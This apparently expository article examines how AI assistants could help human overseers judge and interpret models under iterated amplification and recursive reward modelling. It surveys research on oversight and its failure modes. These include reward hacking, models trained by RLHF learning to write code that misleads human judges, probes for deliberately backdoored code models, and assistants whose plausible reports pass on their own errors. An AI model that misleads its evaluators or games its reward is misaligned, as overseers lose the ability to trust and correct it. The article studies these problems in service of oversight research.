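# AI assistants as interpreters for human overseers in iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

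## Why people need help to judge and interpret models

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two 2018 proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results a person cannot judge alone. In both, AI assistants do part of the judging to help a person reach a verdict. An assistant could, for example, interpret the model being judged (the target model) by examining its inner workings and describing them to the person. This idea draws on research into training models from human judgement and on interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Both fields now deal with models whose work or inner workings a person cannot check unaided.

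### Training a model from human judgement

A program can score a model's performance on some tasks. It can determine who won a game of Go, for example, and a model can learn from that result alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed iterated amplification, calls this an algorithmic training signal and observes that most useful tasks lack one. For those tasks, people have to supply the signal, either by demonstrating the task for the model to imitate or by judging the model's own attempts.

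Demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Nobody can easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, but a person who watches a video of it can say whether it is moving well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that difference. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict these choices. It gives every step of behaviour a number, and the totals for two clips, R₁ and R₂, yield the probability that a person prefers the first:

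P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system, by trial and error, to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The steps ran at the same time, so people kept comparing new behaviour and the reward model kept changing with their answers. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula.

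Developers of language models use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual order of steps. Developers start with a model trained to predict text, fine-tune it on good human demonstrations, fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and optimise the language model against that reward model. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the choices directly, but they still depend on people choosing well.

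Developers increasingly use programs to check models' answers where they can. They do so because, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains, learned reward models are open to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score stands for. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution leaves less room for this. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be put in a form that a program can check, and learned reward models are still used for it. Developers therefore rely most on human judgement for the tasks where that judgement is hardest to check.

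### Where unaided judgement fails

A reward model reproduces the mistakes in the judgements it learns from. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for this in 2017 by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to sound confident.

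Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In their programming experiment, a model with seven billion weights wrote solutions to exercises from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per exercise. Human judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers simulated a hurried judge by rewarding the model during training for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. After training, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run the code and write their own tests.

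In one exercise, the model wrote one incorrect program before the reinforcement learning and another after it. The earlier program put its main logic in a short separate function, where judges could easily find the mistake. The later one used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the judges relied on testing instead. It passed every test they wrote, and they saw no sign that it was the worse program. They found it more convincing than the earlier one, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

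Across the sample, human approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Judges accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the increase. In a second experiment, on questions about long passages of text, training with a reward model learned from public votes between chatbots raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the gap between the reward and the truth.

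These models were small by current standards, the judges had limited time, and the programming reward only imitated human judgement, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But people still have trouble judging what models produce. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills work with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect. The code passed the visible checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers resolving 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners 16.7%, but these groups are too small for precise estimates. The study shows that a reviewer's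 confidence is poor evidence that the review has worked. It cannot show that training produces such defects, because the researchers planted them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this concern to research written by AI systems. It argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones that later reviewers also miss. The paper does not measure this effect, but it proposes the same mechanism as in the programming case.

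A longer list of tests existed that could have helped the programming judges, but other tasks have no such list. Christiano and colleagues gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale", where one person can neither do the task nor take in enough information to judge how well a system did it. The results may eventually show how well the system did, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. A quicker proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, brings back the original problem, because a system can raise it by manipulating them.

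Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate. One approach is to have a model help the evaluator. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write criticisms of summaries, and people who were shown these criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The approach assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw unaided, which is plausible when the criticism names a specific omission that a reader can look up.

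In the same experiments, the researchers also compared how well a model could tell a flawed answer from a sound one with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, and took this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. An overseer (the person whose judgement, with or without assistants, supplies the training signal or the verdict) would want that knowledge too. If it does not appear in a model's outputs, the remaining place to look is inside the model.

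### Looking inside a model

A neural network's internals are its weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing what they output. Outputs alone can mislead because a model that relies on a shortcut may give the same answers on every test as one that applies a sound rule, then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

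The smallest natural unit to examine is the neuron, whose activation is a single number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a neuron's activity often has no single meaning. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept. In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction, written as a list of numbers with one for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each number by that neuron's activation and adding up the results gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present. A common hypothesis is that models store many more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large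 dictionary. Not every concept fits this picture, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce some behaviour. A feature is something the model represents at one point in its computation, and a circuit shows how one such representation leads to the next and finally to an output.

Researchers get evidence about features and circuits by reading a model's activations and by changing them. One way to read activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

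To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two different inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and observe whether the output changes accordingly. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is running. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests. But Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal may not be the model's only representation of it, or a complete one.

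Reading a model's internals does not automatically fix the failure in the programming experiment either. In earlier research, a probe was used on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe identified the flawed programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own model, which had become misleading as a side effect of training, and the probe did little better than guessing. They tested only one kind of probe on one small model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method that finds deliberately trained faults will also find those that arise unintentionally.

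### Understandable to whom

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which fits the overseer's situation well. They argued that some systems, such as one that sorts letters by postcode, do not need explanations, because their errors do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. Explanations are needed when people cannot fully write down what they want from a system or list all the situations in which it might fail. Safety is one of the paper's examples. An explanation then gives a person a chance to notice what the formal specification left out.

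The definition makes success depend on a human's understanding but does not specify which human's. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected this to matter. A doctor at a bedside needs an explanation that takes seconds to absorb, while a scientist may have days. Someone with experience of a task can take in larger pieces of information at once. An account of a circuit that satisfies a specialist may be useless to the official who must decide whether to approve the model. The definition also does not require that a person produce the explanation, or that the person who receives it work unaided.

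Current models are so large that people can hardly interpret them without help. Sparse autoencoders extract millions of features, and a person who spent one minute on each of a million features would need more than eight years of full-time work, without studying how the features interact. Barez and colleagues argue that manual inspection is impractical at this scale and some automation is necessary, but that human judgement remains essential. Language models already describe individual features, and some AI agents now also plan and run interpretability experiments.

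With such help, the overseer judges a report about activations instead of examining them directly. A model writes that report, which can be wrong yet convincing in the same way as the program that passed every test its judges wrote. Assistance also does not reliably improve human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of human raters with and without AI help on a set of safety-related tasks. Unaided committees were right 62.5% of the time, and committees with help were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on the form of help. On questions the assisting model got wrong, accuracy was about 36% without help and about 21% with either form of help. These comparisons were observational, and the raters were not judging explanations of a model's internals. But together with the extra flaws that critiques helped people find, the results suggest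 that an assistant can help a person notice more and can also pass on its own mistakes. If a model's internals are too large for a person to read, what changes when an AI assistant reads and reports on them, and how could the person tell whether the report is true?

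## How iterated amplification trains a model from an assisted person

Iterated amplification is meant to produce capable AI assistants from the judgement of the person they assist. The person answers questions with help from copies of a model, the model learns to give those answers by itself, and the improved model then helps the person with harder questions.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the system in which a person, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of X, the model in training. To answer a question Q, H asks a copy of X a smaller question whose answer would help. H does this a fixed number of times, then uses the replies to give an answer A to Q. Training adjusts X to predict A from Q alone.

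X needs far more examples than a person could produce in this way, so a second model, H', learns to imitate H. It predicts which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the replies. Since H' never has to solve a whole question, Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data than X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
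2. H' trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X, which produces pairs of questions and answers.
4. X trains on these pairs.

H has to contribute throughout training, because X's replies change as X improves and H' must learn how H would respond to the new replies.

At first X answers at random, so H can correctly answer only the questions H could answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns to copy the resulting answers too.

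This resembles expert iteration, a method closely related to the one behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. In expert iteration, a search procedure finds better moves than the model would choose without searching, and the model learns to predict those moves. Iterated amplification, by contrast, has no external objective such as winning the game. X can still improve, because H and several copies of X, working through a question in steps, should answer it better than one copy answering at once. Which answers count as better depends on what H asks and how H weighs the replies. When comparing two designs for a transit system, for example, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then decide how much each one matters. X is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the factual skill, but it will also learn H's mistakes, because nothing outside the loop corrects them.

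X trains on questions and final answers without seeing the subquestions in between, so it can reach an answer by a different method, including one that treats the problem as a whole. If training succeeds, X approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H, but Christiano and colleagues describe the team's division of labour as "discarded as an artifact of training". They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It is also a drawback for an overseer, because the finished model can give a conclusion without the steps that would have supported it.

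### One question, step by step

The simplest task in the 2018 paper uses a permutation, a rule σ that rearranges a set of elements. The expression σ^k(x) means the element reached by starting at x and applying the rule k times. Suppose that σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, and that the question is σ⁵(1). H halves the power, and for an odd power adds one further application of σ:

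σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x)))

| Question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ²(1)? | A copy of X | 6 |
| What is σ²(6)? | A copy of X | 5 |
| What is σ(5)? | A direct lookup | 4 |
| What is σ⁵(1)? | H, from the replies above | 4 |

A single application of σ is a primitive question, for which the system looks up the correct value instead of consulting X. This bases the whole process on true facts about the permutation. X can answer σ² because it learned from cases that H had worked out with two lookups, without X's help. Once X has also learned σ⁵, H can use it to answer σ¹⁰ and σ¹¹. Working out σ⁶³ by lookups alone takes 63 lookups, but H with a well-trained X needs only two calls to X and one lookup.

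If X wrongly answers 2 to the second question, H looks up σ(2), gets 5 and returns a wrong answer without noticing. The combined system is therefore slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X is at the level below, so errors can accumulate.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks. Besides computing powers of a permutation, X had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label belonging to a point's group. The problems grew from 8 elements to 64 as X became more accurate. For comparison, they also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, using ordinary supervised learning. X learned all five tasks through iterated amplification, at worst modestly more slowly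 than with supervised learning.

The supervised models needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Iterated amplification called H between 6,000 times (for the chained variables) and 24,000 times (for the distances). If H were a person, whose time is expensive, that would be a large saving. But the method used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers.

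In these experiments, H was a hand-written algorithm rather than a person. It split the questions, and for these tasks a good split was easy to write down. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account for a general audience, explains that the work left a human H for later because it would have introduced complications. The experiments show that the loop can be stable when someone supplies a good decomposition, but they did not test whether people can find one for a real task.

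The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear among them. For a real task, a designer would have to anticipate what people will ask, because X can be relied on only for the kinds of questions it has been trained on.

### Splitting real tasks

OpenAI explicitly assumed that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller parts of it, and that a person can do very small instances of the task, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Later work gives the first assumption some support. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) had people build programs out of calls to a language model, find the step that was failing, and repair it by splitting it further or supplying more context. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to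 70% at judging whether participants had followed a treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers. The workflow improves the programs but does not then train a model to give their answers directly.

The results are less consistent when a model does the splitting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answer them. People then answered the subtasks on which the model had reported low confidence, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on fact-finding, but fell by 41.7 on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the test covered only 122 questions from eight datasets. People also received just 0.5% of the subtasks for the long passages, so their answers can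 explain little of the 25-point gain.

Accuracy did not change on the three datasets about detecting deception, because the model split up the material it was judging and left out the question about it. For example, when given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes an experiment that was meant to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask served the overall objective. People still had little to do. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model answered 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions, their accuracy was 89.7% unaided and 84.9% with this form of help. Both experiments reverse the roles in the 2018 scheme, where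 H decides what to ask and X replies. Their failures may come from the model's choice of subtasks, so they are only weak evidence against decomposition by people.

Some steps may be impossible to split, whether a person or a program does the splitting. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), software broke four tasks into such small choices that a model with half a billion weights scored about as well as much larger ones. A fifth task, naming an unlabelled shape from a description of its properties, could not be broken up. Scores on it ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for two of the strongest. Describing a feature inside a neural network ends with a similar step, naming a pattern, which decomposition might not make any easier.

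*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that subtasks in safety research can be hard to judge even when they look small. For example, one subtask in judging whether a new model is safe might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is, and experts can disagree about that. The paper accepts that decomposition is still useful if every subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but considers it an open question how far this holds for the research that matters most.

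### A question about a model's internals

Christiano and colleagues considered material too large for a person to read, such as a hundred-page design document, though they did not apply their scheme to a model's internals. H never reads the whole document, but asks about smaller and smaller parts until the questions concern isolated facts. A model's activations are a much larger context. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word) produces about 131 million numbers from a text of 1,000 tokens. The following example of how the scheme could work on activations is hypothetical, but its measurements come from real experiments. X is now an assistant that answers questions about a separate target model.

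Suppose H wants to know whether the target model relies on a user's gender when it gives career advice. H could ask whether gender can be read from the activations, at which layer, and whether changing it alters the advice. Each question leads to measurements, such as the accuracy of a probe trained on layer 5. Code runs the probe and returns a number, much as the lookup returned σ(5). X helps choose and interpret the measurements.

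*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes trained on every layer of a language model that had read messages signed with men's or women's names. At layer 0, before the model had processed the words, the probes did no better than guessing. They identified the name's gender best at layer 5, with 71.7% accuracy. At the same layer, a probe identified a gender-associated feature of the writing itself with 98.8% accuracy. H's question was therefore too coarse, because a model could treat two users differently based on how they write while ignoring their names. H would have to ask about names and writing separately.

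The answer about layer 5 may not carry over to another model either. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) found gender-related neurons concentrated in a few parts of the network, but those parts differed between Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and between datasets. If X learned where to look from one target model, it could confidently direct H to the wrong place in another.

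Editing a model's activations can change its output without removing the information the edit was meant to replace. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited activations in Llama-2-7B to switch the gender they represented, then checked whether the model now favoured words of the new gender. The paper's own method switched the model's preference in 99.2% of cases, but freshly trained probes could still recover the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% before the edit. Steering, a simpler method, switched the preference in 92.6% of cases and left the original gender recoverable with 99.3% accuracy.

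The more thorough edit also disturbed other information. Probes identified a person's profession from the edited activations with 49.5% accuracy, down from 56.2%. If a similar edit changed the target model's career advice, the cause might be this damage to its representation of professions. H would need another subquestion to check whether edits of the same size to unrelated information change the advice as much.

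An edit that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of code-writing models, describes earlier work by Roy and colleagues in which directions that detected signs of hallucination did not correct it. If we could read gender from the model but editing it did not change the advice, the model might be ignoring gender, or the edit might not have changed the form of it that the model uses.

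H might decide that the target model relies on gender if a probe can read gender from the activations, editing that information changes the model's advice, and comparable edits to other information do not. This rule comes from what H means by "relies on", not from the activations, and X would learn it from many such answers, as it learned to weigh the costs and benefits of a transit system. Eventually X could answer directly from the activations, possibly without running any of these tests. An overseer who wanted the evidence would then have to ask for the measurements again.

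### Whether many copies beat one

All of this depends on H and several copies of X doing better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues required little of this collaboration. It can be inefficient, the copies can work one after another, and a 10% improvement would still give X something to learn from. They also expected copies of X to be easier to manage than a team of people, because training gives the copies no purpose except answering the question they are given.

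Most of the evidence comes from systems in which a model or a program does the coordinating, and some of it is encouraging. A survey, *Towards Goal-oriented Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models* (2024), cites experiments in which language models often got a complex question wrong even though they knew the answer to every subquestion it required. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model call itself on pieces of a text, which allowed it to process inputs more than ten times longer than it could read at once. They also trained a small model to work this way, and it outperformed the original by a median of 28%. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model calling itself in this way can, in principle, solve problems using pieces of text that are each exponentially shorter than the single continuous text it would otherwise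 need. The proof does not guarantee that training will teach a model to make the right calls.

Other results depend heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations that used the same amount of computation. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which can be split into separate enquiries. The worst team did 70.0% worse than a single agent on planning, where each step constrains the next. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested questions that require several linked facts. With a total of 500 reasoning tokens per system, a single model averaged 39.0%, compared with 37.6% when the question was split into ordered steps and 34.2% when it was split into parallel subtasks.

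Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing information cannot add to what it reveals about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of C would therefore do at least as well as any reader of M. The guarantee lapses when the reader makes poor use of a long or confusing context, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive there. An assistant facing 131 million activations is likely to be in that position.

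Amplification also does not require equal budgets. H can make fifty calls to X on a question that one copy answers in a single call, as long as the answer is better. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes verified code, shows that splitting a task can make use of a large budget. The system divides its goal into subgoals, and giving more computation to one copy remained better than starting a second copy until about 1,200 calls. For agents working step by step, the limit was about 22 calls.

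But a large budget improves simpler methods too. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, debates between five agents 71.5%, and a plain majority vote among five answers 74.7%. Training X on its own majority votes would therefore also give it a better target than one of its single answers. But voting can only reinforce what X already tends to answer, and it gives H no say in what a good answer is. For questions such as what "relies on gender" should mean, a person is included in order to have that say.

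### Facts that appear only in combination

Splitting a question works when the parts, examined separately, reveal something about the whole. That may not hold for neural networks, because they can spread a concept over many units, a finding that Barez and colleagues trace back to 1986. An example in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper shows an extreme case. Take three independent random bits, and let Y be 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows only two of the bits has an even chance of guessing Y, but the third bit makes it certain. If a network stored a user's gender in this way across three components, three assistants who each examined one component would correctly report that it carried no sign of gender, and H would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent gender.

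H could avoid the mistake by asking each assistant for its bit instead of a judgement about gender. That is easy with three bits, but with millions of activations the assistants have to summarise, and they cannot know which details will matter when combined with parts they have not seen. Models can fail to combine even much smaller amounts of evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave copies of a model different parts of the evidence for a four-choice question and let them debate, the copies scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

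H can also ask about combinations directly. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, the person asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so H would need to suspect which interactions matter before asking about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same difficulty with research findings, which can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated. It argues that existing oversight schemes, including iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to recombine such findings.

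Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help somewhat, which partly answers this objection. A final copy of X can consider the subanswers together with the original question, and X can also learn patterns across the whole context that no subquestion mentioned. This reply is reasonable when the parts contain weak clues, such as a probe that is right 71.7% of the time, because several weak clues can add up. In the three-bit case the parts contain no clue, so H's answers are no better than guesses, or are consistently wrong, and X trains on them anyway. With no external objective to expose the error, X and H would come to agree despite it.

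## How recursive reward modelling uses assistants in evaluation

In recursive reward modelling, the person only has to judge results, whereas in iterated amplification the person has to produce answers, even if copies of the model do much of the work. An agent (a model that acts to complete a task) does the work, and an agent trained earlier helps the person judge how well it went. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) presented the scheme as a research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and stressed that they could not guarantee its success.

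### Each agent helps to judge the next

The scheme repeats ordinary reward modelling, and from the second round on the overseer has help:

1. The overseer judges the work of a first agent, A₁, unaided, and these judgements train A₁ by way of a reward model.
2. A₁ helps the overseer judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, and the assisted judgements train A₂ in the same way.
3. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the overseer judge, and so train, agent Aₖ.

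Recursive reward modelling depends on the assistant's task being simpler and narrower, at every step, than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate. In one of the paper's examples, A₂ writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every training signal would be far too much work, so A₁ summarises the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the overseer can judge A₁'s help directly.

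In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes how the levels might build up in software. People cannot reliably find every bug in a large program, but if an assistant points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, they can check the claim. Sometimes only a long and complicated test can demonstrate the bug, and the overseer then needs a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

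In their 2018 description of recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues list things that people cannot evaluate directly, such as machine code, a folded protein, a gene newly introduced into an ecosystem and "the internal activations of a neural network". They also list ways an assistant could help, including "interpreting agent Aₖ's internals", but give no worked example of it. The scheme implies that the assistant would have to learn interpretation as a separate task, with the overseer rewarding good interpretations and marking down bad ones. An overseer who could not tell them apart would train the assistant to produce interpretations that merely sound right.

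An assistant could also interpret the reward model. The reward model is separate from the agent, so examining it could show what the agent's training encourages, and Leike and colleagues expect it to be easier to understand than the agent. But someone would still have to examine the agent, because it can fail to learn the behaviour that a sound reward model encourages, for example if it explores too little during training.

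Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification. In both, a person works with AI assistants, and the combined system, Amplify^H(X) in the earlier notation, supplies the training signal. But in the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, X learns by copying the combined system's answers, so in any one round it can at best match them. In recursive reward modelling, the combined system only scores what Aₖ does, so Aₖ may find a solution that the overseer would never have thought of but can recognise as good.

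The drawback is that the scheme does not require Aₖ to reason as the overseer would. An overseer may also give feedback on how an agent reached its result, but Leike and colleagues warn that this is hard when the agent is not very interpretable. They acknowledge that training a model to imitate expert reasoning aims for better interpretability and more trust than their own approach, but they doubt whether it could compete economically.

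### Is judging easier than producing?

Recursive reward modelling depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Evaluation could be easier because it takes less labour, fewer insights or less computation. If the assumption holds, an overseer with an assistant can evaluate an agent that is about as capable as the assistant.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defends this assumption with figures from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that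 the committees were right, since both may favour the same kind of plausible but flawed paper.

Leike also gives exceptions. Anyone with the right software can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a product works, and the market is full of poor products. Judging is even harder when the author wants to deceive. Leike thinks that if a reviewer cannot safely run a program because they suspect it contains malicious code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

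Since assistants do part of the judging, it also matters whether models are better at judging output than at producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they could verify a fact better than they could produce it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact during training. The paper also cites work by West and colleagues on other kinds of task, in which models produced good output but were worse at judging it. An assistant's advantage as a judge therefore has to be measured for each task.

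Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails when an answer can take only a few values, as with a yes-or-no question. But they say it holds again once the overseer also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The usefulness of an assistant that interprets models depends heavily on whether this is true of its explanations.

Suppose an assistant examines a target model and reports only that "this model is deceptive". To check the report, the overseer has to find out whether the model is deceptive, which is the task they gave the assistant. But the assistant needs no skill to produce such a report, because it could guess.

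Now suppose the assistant explains itself. The target model told a customer that a product was in stock. According to the assistant, the model's activations represented the product as sold out, and editing that representation changed the reply. The overseer can look up the stock record, run the conversation again and repeat the edit. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, calls checks of this kind bounded, and agrees that with them, overseeing work takes less effort than doing it. But it argues that other checks are unbounded and require full competence in the subject. The overseer would face several of these, including deciding whether the pattern in the activations stands for "sold out" or for something that often accompanies it, such as a recent mention of stock levels, and whether the model misled the customer or failed to use information it had. A person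 who could settle these questions could probably have found much of the explanation without help.

Asking for an explanation therefore only partly restores the assumption. It gives the overseer specific claims to check, which makes it easy to catch an assistant that invents its measurements but much harder to catch one that measures correctly and misinterprets the result. *Ascertaining Learning* adds that people are poor judges of their own understanding, especially the least competent, so an overseer may accept a fluent explanation without noticing that it was too hard to assess.

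A verdict that a model is not deceptive is even harder to evaluate. A single clear case can support the claim that a model is deceptive, but the claim that it is not deceptive covers everything the model might do. The assistant can only explain this verdict by listing what it looked for, and the overseer has to judge whether the list was long enough.

### "There is an x such that for all y"

Leike and colleagues use an analogy with logic to describe how an assistant could help with claims about every case. They take it from an earlier proposal by Irving and colleagues for training models through debate. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes some behaviour x, and the overseer checks whether it is good. This resembles a formula with one quantifier:

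∃x φ(x)

The formula means "there is an x for which φ is true", where φ is the overseer's check. One example is a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding such a route can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one.

Adding an assistant allows a second quantifier:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This means "there is an x such that, for all y, φ is true". Suppose that x is a program meant to sort any three numbers, y is an input, and φ(x, y) means that program x sorts input y correctly. A₂ proposes a program that compares the first two numbers, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, does the same with the second and third, and then stops. This program correctly sorts four of the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3. A₁'s job is to find an input on which it fails. If A₁ offers 3, 2, 1, the program returns 2, 1, 3, and the overseer can see at once that this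 is wrong without understanding the program.

If A₁ offers 1, 3, 2 instead, the program returns 1, 2, 3 and the overseer accepts it. The formula covers every y, but the overseer sees only the y A₁ chose. The overseer could try all six orders of three numbers, but ten numbers have more than 3.6 million orders, so the verdict then depends on how well A₁ searches.

Each further agent adds a quantifier to the formula. If demonstrating a bug requires a complicated test, as in Leike's talk, the formula becomes "there is a program such that, for every alleged bug, there is a reply that refutes the allegation". Leike and colleagues see two reasons for optimism. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are harder to solve than to check, which supports the assumption about evaluation. Mathematicians can also write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating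 quantifiers, so the scheme might cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy holds only if the overseer can evaluate φ quickly and correctly once x and y are fixed. This is easy when φ checks whether three numbers are in order. But if φ(x, y) means "model x does not deceive anyone in conversation y", the overseer may be unable to tell whether the conversation contains deception, even if the assistant has found the right one. Interpreting the model's internals could help the overseer tell, but only if the overseer can judge the interpretation.

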